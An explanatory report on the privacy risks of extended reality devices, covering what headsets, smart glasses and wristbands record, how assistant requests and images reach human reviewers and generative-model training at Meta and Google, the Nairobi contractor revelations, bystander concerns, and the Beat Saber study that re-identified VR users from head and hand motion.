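# Privacy and security risks of extended reality data used to train generative AI

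## What headsets, smart glasses and AI assistants record, and how it reaches a generative model

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, all of which the user sees through a device worn on the head. Virtual reality replaces the real scene with a simulated one. Augmented reality adds digital elements to the real scene, and mixed reality lets those elements interact with the room. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study on Benefits and Challenges to Freedom of Expression* (2026) gives the example of a virtual puppy that the wearer trains to sit on a real living-room rug. *Examination of technology* (2025), by the four Australian regulators in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, found no standard vocabulary and no consensus on where one term ends and the next begins.

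XR devices have to track the wearer's body. A headset, for example, must detect which way the wearer is facing to draw the right part of the scene. Many devices now also include an AI assistant, a program that answers spoken or visual requests and records them. The assistant usually runs on a generative model, an AI model that learns patterns from examples and uses them to produce text, images, sound or movement.

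The worry about products that combine body sensors with a learning system involves several steps. A sensor records a person. A company puts some of the recording into a training set, the examples from which a model learns. The recording then leaks through the model, or is stolen or sold, and somebody uses it to deceive the person it describes. Each step can happen without the next, so each needs its own evidence, starting with what the devices record.

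A headset, such as Meta Quest or Apple Vision Pro, covers the eyes with a display and tracks the wearer's movements. Smart glasses look like ordinary eyewear but have cameras, microphones and usually an assistant, and some have a display in the lens. According to The Decoder's *Google positions Gemini as the glue for its new XR ecosystem*, Google divides smart glasses into display AI glasses and audio AI glasses, and puts cameras and microphones in all of them so that its assistant, Gemini, can take in the wearer's surroundings. Samsung's Gemini glasses go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December 2026, according to a Japanese news report, ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026).

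Smart glasses without a display don't overlay anything on the wearer's view, so on a strict definition they are not XR. For privacy it makes more sense to include them, since they have the same cameras and microphones. The practical difference is that many of a headset's sensors point at the wearer, while those on glasses mostly point at other people.

### What each sensor measures

Head tracking is the hardest kind of sensing for a headset to do without. Motion chips measure how the headset turns and accelerates, and the system works out the position and direction of the headset and hand controllers. Meta's (2026) privacy policy for its headsets, glasses and wristbands lists this position and direction data among the data it collects, along with the speed of the controllers and changes such as ducking during a game. Meta presents hand, eye and face tracking as features the wearer can choose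 to enable, but does not present tracking of the headset's position as a choice.

Each reading of a tracked object's position takes three numbers (left or right, up or down, forward or back), and its orientation takes four in the usual notation for rotations, the quaternion. A headset with two controllers therefore produces 21 numbers per reading. At 90 readings a second, that is 1,890 numbers a second, or about 6.8 million an hour. At four bytes per number, an hour of data takes up about 27 megabytes, roughly the size of ten phone photographs, so storing it costs almost nothing.

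The number of readings overstates how much information they contain, because a head hardly moves in a ninetieth of a second and each reading nearly repeats the one before. But the repetition helps anyone trying to recognise the wearer, since standing height, reach and a habitual way of turning show up repeatedly in the same stream.

Hand and body tracking without controllers relies on the headset's cameras. Software on the headset finds points such as knuckles, arms and torso, fits a generic body model to them, and deletes both the images and the points during processing. It keeps estimates of body proportions, hand size and pose. Under the British edition of Meta's *Hand and Body Privacy Notice* (2023), these estimates may be sent to Meta's servers, for instance to move an avatar in a multiplayer game. Meta keeps the hand size there for up to 90 days. The American edition, Meta's *Hand and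 Body Privacy Notice* (2025), contains the same commitment to delete images.

Eye cameras inside the headset serve as a pointing device. Apple's Vision Pro uses LEDs and infrared cameras to project invisible patterns of light onto each eye, so that the wearer can choose a button by looking at it and tapping two fingers together (Apple, *Eyes, Hands & Privacy*, 2025). Meta's Quest Pro also uses eye tracking to sharpen the picture where the wearer is looking and to move an avatar's eyes.

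The amount of data that leaves the device depends on the maker. According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), software on the headset turns the eye images into "abstracted gaze data", an estimate of where the eyes point, and then deletes the images. Meta's servers may process this estimate so that an avatar can make eye contact with other players, and any app that the wearer approves receives it live. Crash logs may include the estimate and the calibration data, a set of correction factors for each eye.

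Apple is stricter. It does not share eye input with apps or websites or receive it itself, and the measurements that the Vision Pro takes during setup stay on the device. In *EyeSight & Privacy* (2025), Apple makes the same promise about the data used for the headset's outer display, which shows an image of the wearer's eyes. Magic Leap permits much more on its Magic Leap 2 headset. Its transparency policy for developers covers apps that stream eye images to another screen or send pupil sizes to a server, so even raw eye data can leave the headset.

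The Quest Pro's inward-facing face cameras work like its eye cameras. Software on the headset converts images of the face into generic expressions, such as a broad smile or a frown, to animate the avatar. According to Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025), the images never reach Meta, but the expressions can reach its servers and any app with the wearer's permission.

Headsets use outward-facing cameras to track their position in the room and help the wearer avoid furniture. Meta's headsets process the raw images on the device, but Meta may collect the resulting data on the size of walls, surfaces and objects and their distance from the headset. Apple's Vision Pro creates a three-dimensional mesh of the room, which stays on the device and is encrypted if the owner has set a passcode. According to 9to5Mac, Vision Pro apps have no access to data about the surroundings by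 default and can request it only when they take over the whole view.

Smart glasses wearers often want the picture itself, so raw images do leave the device whenever they share them or ask the assistant about them. Those images include bystanders. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, notes in *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows* that bystanders may not know that a device is collecting data about them, let alone where the data goes.

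Microphones pick up commands, dictation and whatever else is audible. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Gemini on its XR system, that recording may begin a few seconds before activation and that a noise resembling the wake phrase can activate the assistant. For Quest headsets, Meta (2025) transcribes the wearer's speech and deletes the audio immediately afterwards unless the wearer has chosen to store it. Meta does not specify in that notice whether transcription happens on the headset or on a server.

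Wristbands are the newest of these devices. Meta's band reads the electrical activity of the muscles as the wearer makes a gesture, a technique called surface electromyography. Software on the band combines that signal with motion readings and turns it into a command. A pinch of finger and thumb can start music on a pair of glasses, and writing in the air can enter text. Under Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), the raw signal can leave the band when a wearer reports a fault. The wearer may have to repeat gestures or handwrite words, and Meta stores those signals with the wearer's account, partly to develop its products, until the wearer deletes them.

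The assistant's log collects data captured by the device's sensors. Gemini's log can include the wearer's questions, the photographs and video that went with them, the answers, and an approximate location. Before storing the location, Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Google automatically deletes the log after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

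### One recording, four kinds of data

Suppose a woman wearing a headset with eye tracking walks through a virtual shop. The system records a single stream of readings, each giving the position of the headset, the direction of her gaze and the time. That stream can reveal biometric, behavioural and inferred data about her. Biometric data measures the body or its movements in ways that can identify a person, such as her height and the way her eyes jump from point to point (legal definitions are narrower and differ between countries). Behavioural data describes what she did, such as stopping at the prams three times and coming back on Tuesday. Inferred data is a conclusion drawn from the rest, such as that she is expecting a baby. She told nobody this and no sensor measured it, and it may be wrong, since she could be shopping for her sister.

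All four came from one stream, so deletion offers less reassurance. A headset that discards its eye images still keeps enough data to support the rest. Meta argues in its hand-tracking notice that the derived data "is not unique to you" because many people would share a hand size of "1". That is true of one number, but the argument does not extend to thousands of successive poses, whose pattern over time identifies the person.

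Research on such patterns has focused mostly on identifying people. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data in XR. Of the 62 that carried out an attack, 49 tried to recognise or re-identify people, meaning to link a nameless recording to a known person or to another recording of the same person. Fewer tried to infer health or bodily signals such as heart rate (eight papers), demographic facts such as age (eight), states of mind (seven), or behaviour or preferences (three). The pram example belongs to the last group.

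The gap probably has more to do with what researchers have chosen to study than with technical difficulty. An attacker who has trained a program to identify people from their movements can often train again with the same data and method, replacing the names with labels such as gender. FPF's analysts list sexual orientation, race, ADHD, autism and schizophrenia among the things an organisation might try to infer from gaze and pupils, "whether accurate or not". A wrong inference can also harm someone if a company acts on it.

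### How the data reaches a generative model

When a wearer asks a question, the assistant sends the words, and perhaps a photograph, to the model. The model answers, but answering does not change it. Training is a separate operation in which engineers adjust the model's internal numbers using examples, and the model can retain some of what those examples contain. Between the two, human reviewers often read or listen to users' requests, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve the model. The same photograph can be part of a question, then be shown to a reviewer, then become a training example, so a person may see it even if no model retains it.

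The companies are fairly open about what they do with assistant requests. Meta stores text transcripts from the Quest assistant by default, for purposes "including training and refining Meta AI services and features". It stores voice recordings as well only if the wearer turns storage on. Trained reviewers may then listen to the recordings with the pitch altered, and Meta keeps the recordings for up to a year.

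Meta's 2026 policy is less clear about pictures from headsets. The relevant sentence could cover the photographs and video that a wearer submits to the assistant, or only the accompanying text. For its glasses, Meta explicitly names photographs and video.

When Google's Keep activity setting is on, the company uses chats, uploads and transcripts of live conversations to improve its services, including by training generative models. It excludes audio, live video and shared screens unless the user opts in. Human reviewers see some chats. Google disconnects the chats they see from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes everything.

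With the setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, which also shares up to the last 24 hours of conversation. Google says that no Gemini setting controls its processing of chats into anonymised data for improving its services. It is unclear how much of this happens on the glasses. Before the launch, eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* noted that Google had not documented how it would divide the work among glasses, phone and cloud.

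In the notices discussed here, no company states that gaze, facial expression, hand pose or head movement data from consumer devices is used to train a generative model. Meta gives narrower purposes in its notices on eyes and faces: running the feature, animating avatars and diagnosing crashes. If wearers agree to share additional data, Meta also uses it to "personalize your experiences and improve Meta Quest".

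That last purpose is broad. According to Android Authority's *Meta Quest headsets to start collecting 'anonymized' data after next update* (2024), Meta emailed Quest owners in 2024 to announce that it would collect "anonymized" data on hand and body movement, eye tracking and the physical environment, giving better experiences as the reason. A movement model trained on that data might well count as an improvement. Meta neither says in these notices that it builds one from the data nor rules it out, so it is unknown whether the data is used this way. The question hardly arises for gaze data on Apple's devices, because Apple never receives it.

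Meta discloses one kind of training on behaviour in VR, though the system it trains may not be generative. Its social platform, Worlds, continuously records the last few minutes of users' sound, video and interactions. If a user reports abuse, Meta uses the attached recording to investigate and to train its systems against harmful behaviour, then deletes it unless it has a legal reason to keep it.

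Apps can also send what a device records to a generative model. Google, for example, is giving outside developers access to its live Gemini service for glasses. The Council of Europe's study describes how easy it has become to connect a language model to a virtual character that monitors and joins a conversation among human users. The model receives whatever the character hears in real time. The developer and the model's supplier determine whether that data is later used for training, and the headset maker may have no say.

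### Who can get at it

Ibragimov and colleagues classify potential attackers who might misuse motion data by their position in the system. They assume that these attackers don't have to break in, because ordinary sensing, play and sharing already give them access.

The device maker has the most access to the data a device records. It controls the sensors and the operating system, so it can read the signal before any software protection is applied, and it may also decide whether that protection is on. The maker is deterred from misusing data because it is publicly known and risks lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to its reputation.

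Apps and other users get lower-quality data and leave less evidence of collecting it. An app must ask permission before it receives some data streams. Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR* lists separate permissions for coarse and fine eye tracking, face tracking, hand tracking and knowledge of the room. Once permission is granted, control over the data rests largely on contract. Under Oculus' *Developer Data Use Policy* (Oculus is the older name of Meta's headset business), developers may use headset position, hand tracking, camera and microphone data only for listed purposes. But Meta tells wearers that it does not control how an outside app uses, stores or shares gaze data. Other users can film an avatar and recover its joint movements from the video without the app's cooperation, although the clip may be short or shot from a bad angle.

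Some parties get recordings after they have been stored, for example in a research dataset, an app's logs or a game's public leaderboard. They can work only with what the release preserved. When the data is public, it may be impossible to find out who used it. Ibragimov and colleagues cite a collection of movement recordings from as many as 105,000 people, which researchers assembled from files that players had uploaded themselves. Anyone who downloads such a collection can train a generative or other model on it without asking the headset's maker.

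The same paper describes how movement data could make a leaked password more damaging. An attacker who has the password to one XR account could compare the movements recorded on it with those on other accounts, find a second account that belongs to the same person, and try the same password there, all without talking to the victim.

Social engineering means deceiving a person into revealing information or taking a harmful step, and phishing is social engineering by message. A mass phishing email can be vague because the sender needs only a few replies from thousands of recipients, but a message aimed at one person has to contain something true about that person. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum warns that XR may open new avenues for scams, and that the amount and sensitivity of the data behind XR products may make scams worse.

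The assistant's log would be more useful to a scammer than motion data. The log is already in words, often the wearer's own, and may mention an employer, a hotel or a sick relative. A minute of tracking a headset and two controllers produces 113,400 numbers, which someone must match to a name and then interpret. The companies also document how assistant logs reach training more clearly than they do for any other XR data.

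## Meta's smart glasses: from a wearer's question to AI training data

Meta makes its smart glasses with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica under the Ray-Ban and Oakley names. The glasses connect to the Meta AI app on the wearer's phone, and the assistant is also called Meta AI. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026).

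Meta's smart glasses are an unusually well-documented example of how XR data gets into a training set. Meta has published its rules for the glasses, and workers who labelled wearers' pictures have told reporters what the pictures showed.

### Two pictures from one camera

Suppose a tourist wearing the glasses gets out of her car beside a café. She presses the button on the frame to photograph the street, then asks, "Hey Meta, will I get a ticket if I park here?" The question comes from Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a paper about people other than the wearer. Seconds after the first picture, the same camera takes another for the assistant, and the same people at the café tables may be in both. Only the assistant's picture can become training data without her doing anything more.

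The street photograph stays on the glasses until she imports it to her phone. It then passes through temporary storage in the Meta AI app, which is soon cleared, and ends up in the phone's own photo app, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. This process does not require a copy on Meta's servers, but she can create one by turning on cloud media, an optional setting that some features need, such as sending a photograph by voice. Meta deletes the cloud copy after 30 days, according to its *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Meta also says it does not use the content of these photographs for training or advertising, whether cloud media is on or off, as reported in Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026).

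Meta handles the parking picture differently. The glasses take it so that the assistant can answer her question, and it never appears in her gallery. Meta receives the picture, the model reads the sign and answers, and Meta keeps the picture unless she has refused storage. Contractors may then look at it and label it for training. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company filters this data to protect privacy and help keep identifying information from reviewers.

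*Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026) reports that reviewers label what appears in an image so that the model learns to interpret similar scenes better, and read transcripts to check whether the assistant answered correctly. With the tourist's picture, a reviewer might outline the sign, copy out its wording and mark the answer wrong because the assistant missed the words "residents only". The reviewer would also see the people at the café tables, who are irrelevant to the task, unless Meta's filter had blurred them.

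The tourist has the most control before she asks her question. Turning off "Hey Meta" in the app stops the glasses from responding to the wake phrase, although the touchpad on the frame still starts the assistant, according to Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses*. Since September 2026, she has also been able to ask her question and refuse storage of the picture through a setting. She has fewer options once Meta has processed the picture. According to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for shop staff, wearers can delete the history of a live AI session, a continuous conversation in which the assistant sees through the camera. The guide does not cover copies that reviewers have already labelled.

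She can also share the street photograph with Meta AI later, and the assistant's rules apply to it from then on.

### The recording of her voice

Meta also receives a recording of the tourist's question. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), in force since 22 July 2025, the recording includes any background noise, so it may include a friend talking beside her. Meta transcribes the recording, uses the transcript to carry out the request, and by default keeps both for up to a year.

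Software and trained reviewers then go through the stored recordings. A reviewer might check whether the glasses played the next song when a wearer asked for it. Before the review, Meta changes the pitch, as it does with Quest recordings, which disguises the voice somewhat but leaves the words and the accent. Removing the accent would make the recordings less useful to Meta, which wants them partly to help its products handle regional dialects. Reviewers can still hear private details, such as a wearer's request for a reminder about Thursday's biopsy.

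Meta's notice describes a narrower use of audio for training than many headlines do. It uses the word "training" for speech technologies, such as software that turns speech into text, but mentions only improving the assistant itself. Meta therefore clearly uses voice recordings to train speech recognition, but it is less clear how far they also shape the generative model that composes the answers. The transcripts are more likely to shape that model, because it works with text.

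Accidental recordings are stored with intentional ones. Meta deletes a recording within 90 days of detecting that the wearer did not mean to wake the assistant, but accidents that its systems miss can stay for up to a year, like any other request. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta’s ‘Pervert Glasses’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in October 2026 owners complained on online forums that their glasses had recorded conversations without consent after a software update. Meta replied that it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause.

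An American wearer cannot turn off storage of her voice recordings, but she can delete them individually or all at once in the app's voice activity log, and can download them first. Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* also covers these options. Once she deletes the recordings, Meta stops using them to improve its products. Deletion does not immediately remove a recording's influence on a speech model already trained on it, so deleting promptly protects her more than deleting in the eleventh month.

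Meta's rules elsewhere undercut the idea that the assistant needs this storage. The Indian edition of Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) gives wearers separate switches for sound and transcripts. Meta keeps sound only if the wearer opts in and keeps transcripts unless the wearer opts out. With both switches off, Meta deletes everything right after processing, and voice controls still work. Owners in the European Union can also refuse storage of recordings, according to Engadget, as can owners of Ray-Ban Stories, Meta's older glasses. Quest wearers, who use the same assistant, have the choice too. The Canadian edition of the notice (2025) matches the American one, and Meta chose not to give owners of the newer glasses in either country this option.

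### How the rules changed, 2024 to mid-2026

Meta's rule on pictures is older than its present rule on voices. In October 2024, Meta confirmed that it may train on images that owners in the United States and Canada submit to the assistant, according to Slashdot's *Meta Confirms It Will Use Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Images for AI Training*, which summarised a TechCrunch story. Emil Vazquez, a policy communications manager at Meta, told TechCrunch that images and videos shared with Meta AI "may be used to improve it", as quoted in TechRadar's *Your Ray-Ban smart glasses photos are helping to train Meta AI*. At the time, owners could still refuse to have their voice recordings stored when they set up the assistant, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice*.

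On 29 April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025), Meta emailed Ray-Ban Meta owners about two changes. It would store voice recordings by default and no longer let owners turn storage off, and the assistant could use the camera unless the owner turned off "Hey Meta". MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) quotes the email.

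Meta spokesperson Albert Aydin told The Verge at the time that photographs in the wearer's camera roll, including those taken by voice command, were still not used for training, according to The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default*. So the training rule for pictures had not changed, but the email widened the group it applied to. Every owner who left the wake phrase on now had an assistant that could use the camera, and one question about something in view was enough to send Meta an image it could train on.

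Meta began using Europeans' interactions with the assistant to improve its AI later than it did elsewhere, on 27 May 2026, according to Sunglass Hut. Until then, Meta had not trained the model behind the glasses' assistant on information from users of its apps in the EU.

### What reviewers in Nairobi saw

All these rules came with assurances about filtering. The first public test of those assurances came from people who reviewed the footage. At the end of February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* began publishing an investigation into contractors in Kenya who labelled footage from the glasses. *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (Nag, 2026), an article in the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen*, features Julia Lindblom, one of the reporters.

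The reviewers worked in Nairobi for Sama, a company that labels data for AI developers. According to Ticong, they told the Swedish reporters that they had seen footage of people using the toilet and watching pornography, as well as recordings from glasses left running in a private space. Cole (2026) reports in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* that they also described sexual and violent footage.

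Meta told the BBC that contractors sometimes review images and videos that people share with Meta AI, and that it filters the data first, for example by blurring faces. Sources in the investigation said the filter does not always work. Both sides agree that contractors look at wearers' pictures to improve the system, but they disagree about how often reviewers can tell who is in them.

The workers' accounts are good evidence that intimate images got through the filter, but they don't reliably show how often. Ticong doesn't say how many reviewers spoke or what share of the images were intimate, and reviewers are more likely to remember and report an intimate image than hundreds of mundane ones.

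It raises doubt about Meta's central assurance that only what a wearer shares leaves her device, because wearers are unlikely to have chosen to share footage recorded while they were using the toilet. Some of this footage may have come from accidental activations or from live AI sessions that the wearer forgot to end. More than 70 people have sued Meta in the United States over the exposure of intimate images to labelling workers, and according to Yildirim they claim that they often did not know their glasses had captured those moments. If they are right, what Meta counts as shared includes material that wearers never decided to share.

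The pictures were exposed to reviewers who had legitimate access and whose job was to look at them, without any theft, leak or memorisation by a model. Nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that any reviewer used the pictures to deceive a wearer, and an image without a name would be hard to use that way.

Meta ended the contract with Sama less than two months after the first reports, according to Cole, but other contractors continued to do the reviewing. In early August 2026 Meta's spokesperson told Engadget that the company sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with the assistant, "as many other companies do". On 6 August *The Guardian* published its own investigation into images that wearers send to Meta AI, and Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) concluded from it that human contractors can review the footage.

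Engadget also pointed out that blind people and people with low vision bear most of the risk. Meta promotes the glasses to them, and they may ask the assistant to look at things many times a day. A blind wearer may show the camera a bank letter that a sighted wearer could read unaided, and a reviewer may then read it too.

### The September 2026 setting

In late September 2026, owners of Meta's smart glasses became able to turn off a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences", which applies to the image the glasses capture when a wearer asks the assistant about something in front of her. With the setting off, Meta does not store the image, show it to reviewers or train on it, according to *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026), which reported the terms from Meta's help page. The only drawback Meta mentions is that visual reminders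 may work less well. *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) also presented the setting as a control over human review.

Owners who want to refuse must change a setting, which Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (2026) described as an opt-out. In November, Komando told American owners to turn it off under Meta AI in the settings for the glasses. Meta also offers the choice during initial setup and in an app notification, so new owners will probably see it. Someone who has had a pair since 2023 and swipes notifications away may never notice it. Neither Komando nor The News International lists the countries where the setting applies.

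Turning the setting off does not affect pictures that Meta has already processed, voice interactions, or anything the wearer shares with the assistant through Messenger or Instagram. It also does not affect data about an image, such as exposure settings and the AI's text description of it.

Suppose a wearer asks the assistant which of the boxes on her kitchen table holds the evening tablets. With the setting off, Meta discards the photograph, but the setting doesn't cover the text description, which could record a kitchen table, three pill boxes and the name of a heart drug. Someone planning to deceive her would find the description easier to use than the photograph because, like the rest of the assistant's log, it is already in words.

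Google's rules for Gemini are the closest comparison. Google leaves audio out of training unless the user opts in, whereas Meta gives American owners a switch for pictures but none for voice. Meta promises to stop using a voice recording once the wearer deletes it, while Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen even after the user deletes them. Google's rules have been tested less on glasses because Samsung's pair is not yet on sale. Before February 2026, outsiders also had little evidence of how Meta's rules worked in practice.

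### Questions as a record of habits

Besides training AI on what wearers ask, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to target advertising since December 2025. A single question about a parking sign is worth little to an advertiser, but six months of questions can show where a wearer eats, which ingredients she avoids, what she is thinking of buying and which languages she struggles with.

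Meta says it does not use the content of photographs and videos for advertising, but this assurance applies to those a wearer takes for herself, not to what she says to the assistant about a picture. If she holds up two tents in a shop and asks which tent is better for snow, Meta can learn from her question alone that she is buying a tent and going somewhere cold.

Meta separately records how the wearer uses the device. According to a Meta help page, the company automatically uses what it calls Essential Data to keep glasses and wristbands working and secure. As with its headsets, owners choose whether to let it use Additional Data for other purposes. In the United States, the wearer has no such choice about whether Meta stores her spoken questions.

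An advertiser and a fraudster would want much the same facts from this record, because both need to know what a particular person is likely to respond to. Advertising does not itself give those facts to a fraudster, who would first have to steal or buy them.

### The people in the picture

Meta's main defence of the glasses is that the wearer decides who sees her photographs. Meta (2026) says "You, and only you" can see them unless she chooses to share them. This defence is fairly convincing for the street photograph in the tourist's gallery. The picture is stored on her own devices, as it would be if she had taken it with a phone, and the glasses have a light on the front to warn people, which a phone lacks.

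Only the wearer has a choice about the parking picture. The man at the nearest café table has not accepted Meta's terms and cannot see how she has set the app. Sunglass Hut says wearers are responsible for getting consent before photographing people, but nobody is going to get permission from everyone at the nearby tables before asking about a parking sign.

A bystander may not know that the glasses have taken a picture. A white light on the front blinks when the camera takes a photograph or video for the gallery. Covering the light disables the camera, and in the summer of 2026 Meta extended this to glasses whose owner has physically damaged the light. Some sellers still offer accessories that get round the detection, according to Engadget. In August 2026 a woman who had been secretly filmed with the glasses protested that she "had no say", according to CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by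 Meta AI smart glasses*.

But the light stays off when the assistant uses the camera, except on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose design does not allow the light to stay off. Meta's reasons, given in *Bystander Privacy*, are that people would stop noticing a light that blinked through every conversation with the assistant, and that a wearer who wants a menu translated does not intend to save or share a picture of the restaurant.

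The worry about people ceasing to notice is reasonable. The argument from the wearer's intentions leaves out Meta, which does save the picture by default and may show it to contractors. On most of the glasses, then, the light warns bystanders about pictures that stay with the wearer and is dark for the ones that can reach a training set. (Sunglass Hut gives a different account of live AI, in which the light stays on for the whole session.)

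In place of the light, Meta promises to remove key identifying information from pictures that the assistant uses. That would be a fair exchange if the removal were reliable, but the reviewers in Nairobi say it is not. Even reliable removal would not answer the objection of Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, which argues in a joint letter that walking through a neighbourhood or shopping there does not amount to blanket permission for commercial AI training. Most passers-by with blurred faces probably lose very little when a model learns to read parking signs from such pictures, but the loss is not small for somebody undressing in a room where a partner has left the glasses on a shelf.

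*Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Dupré, 2026) reports that lawyers added bystanders to a class action against Meta on 1 September 2026. In October, two US senators asked the company whether people can request deletion of the data that its glasses capture. Wearers can open and clear their own logs, but bystanders have no log to open. To find every picture of a bystander, Meta would have to compare that person's face with the faces in its stored images, and so run face recognition on everyone else in them as well.

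## Identifying people by head and hand movement: the Beat Saber study

Most headset wearers probably don't realise that they can be identified from tracking data, which shows only where their head and two hands were at each moment. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, tested this on 55,541 players of the virtual reality game Beat Saber. From 100 seconds of movement, their software picked the right player out of the whole group 94.33% of the time.

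In 1977 the psychologists Cutting and Kozlowski tested whether people could recognise their friends by movement alone. They displayed six people as a few moving points of light on a screen, and friends recognised them 38% of the time, against about 17% for guessing. Studies of headset wearers before 2023 took place in laboratories and involved between 16 and 511 people. The Beat Saber study was over 100 times larger than any of them, and its data came from people playing at home.

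### Where the recordings came from

In Beat Saber, blocks fly towards the player in time with music, and the player slices them with a virtual sabre in each hand. Some players install BeatLeader, an unofficial add-on that ranks them on public leaderboards. When they finish a song, the add-on uploads their score with a recording of their head and hand movements, so that others can replay the performance and check for cheating. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, note that players must still submit a recording with each score and that anyone can download it.

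BeatLeader's administrators gave the researchers 2,669,886 recordings, nearly four terabytes in all, so the study required no hacking. The median recording lasted just under three minutes, and the median player had uploaded 14.

Nair and colleagues argue that the players knew what they were sharing, because the add-on's whole purpose is to share recordings and its privacy policy allows data analysis. That is partly fair, but players can know that a recording is public without knowing what somebody can work out from it. The researchers themselves concede that most people may find their result surprising.

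### From a recording to a name

For each block the player cuts, the software takes the second of movement before the cut and the second after. Each reading has the usual 21 numbers for the position and direction of the head and both hands. For each second, the software reduces each of the 21 to its lowest value, highest value, mean, median and standard deviation, which measures how much the value varied. That makes 105 figures before the cut and 105 after. The researchers added 22 more about the block and the cut, such as the block's position and the speed, angle and accuracy of the swing, for a total of 232 numbers per block.

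The details about the block let the software compare players who are doing the same thing. In a trial with 500 players, the software identified the right player 80.1% of the time from one second of movement alone, 14.8% from the block details alone, and 93.2% from the full row of 232 numbers.

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into fixed categories, then assigns the row to a player, with each player as a category. The researchers used LightGBM, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. The best neural network they tried reached only 84.0% on the same 500 players.

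Training a single LightGBM model on all the players would have taken nearly four terabytes of memory and more than a week, so the researchers split the players among ten models, with about 5,500 in each. Each model predicts one of its own players, with a probability, even when the person who made the movement is not in its group. The highest probability usually comes from the model whose group includes the right player. Ten more models use the same players shuffled into different groups. The correct player tends to be predicted in both rounds, while the wrong predictions tend to differ. Five further models distinguish between players whom the earlier rounds often confused. Accuracy was 90.2% with the first ten models and 94.3% with all 25.

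The researchers trained the models on five minutes of play per person and tested them on separate sessions, almost always from a different day. This stopped the models from simply learning where somebody happened to be standing. Accuracy depended heavily on how much movement the software had to work with:

| Movement used to identify a player | Right player named | Players misnamed, out of 55,541 |
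|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% | about 28,600 |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% | about 14,900 |
| 60 seconds | 92.78% | about 4,000 |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% | about 3,150 |

Height and reach helped the models a lot in identifying players. The two most useful numbers were the headset's highest position before and after the cut, which roughly measures the player's height, and the next six seem to measure arm length. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight numbers carry about 12 bits of information, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart. Telling 55,541 people apart takes nearly 16 bits, so the remaining information had to come from how people move. Movement accounted for 73.9% of what the models gained from all 232 numbers, and fixed body measurements for 22.9%.

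Practice also made players easier to recognise. The software correctly identified players with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time, but did much worse on those with five or fewer. The researchers think that experienced players develop a settled style. If so, the study's headline accuracy applies to players committed enough to install a leaderboard add-on, and someone who has used a headset only twice is probably harder to identify.

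### Why the number of candidates matters

A random guess is right 0.0018% of the time among 55,541 players, compared with 50% of the time between two. Ibragimov and colleagues explain in their survey that an accuracy of 50% is therefore worthless with two candidates but remarkable with 55,000, so accuracies from studies of different sizes can't be compared directly.

Wang (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, shows how group size affects accuracy when the task and the kind of classifier stay the same. The data came from people building virtual structures out of construction toys. The classifier identified 98% of recordings among 24 people, 95% among 48 and 93% among 100. Accuracy falls because a larger group is more likely to include someone of similar build who moves in much the same way. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time with 24 people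 and 1% with 100, so the 93% result is more impressive than the 98%.

Wang also lists earlier identification studies, the first of which reached 100% accuracy among 11 people. That is much weaker evidence than the Beat Saber study's 94.33% because the group was so small. Research on defences often relies on small groups too. Across 50 papers that tested ways of protecting motion data, Ibragimov and colleagues found between 4 and 56,082 participants, with a median of 61. They recommend reporting results for several group sizes, and found only one paper that did so.

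The number of candidates also limits how far the Beat Saber result applies outside the game. Manufacturers sold nearly ten million headsets in 2022 alone, while the study's 55,541 players were still the largest group in any such study when Ibragimov and Ragan wrote in 2026. Nobody knows how accurate identification would be with every headset owner as a candidate. But many real situations involve very few candidates, and height might be enough to tell which member of a household is wearing a shared headset.

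### Guessing age, income and health

In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) studied what else the same recordings reveal about users. In April 2023 they invited BeatLeader users to answer about 50 questions on their background, health, habits and bodies, and to link to their public profiles. They received 1,006 responses and then tried to infer the answers from the recordings alone.

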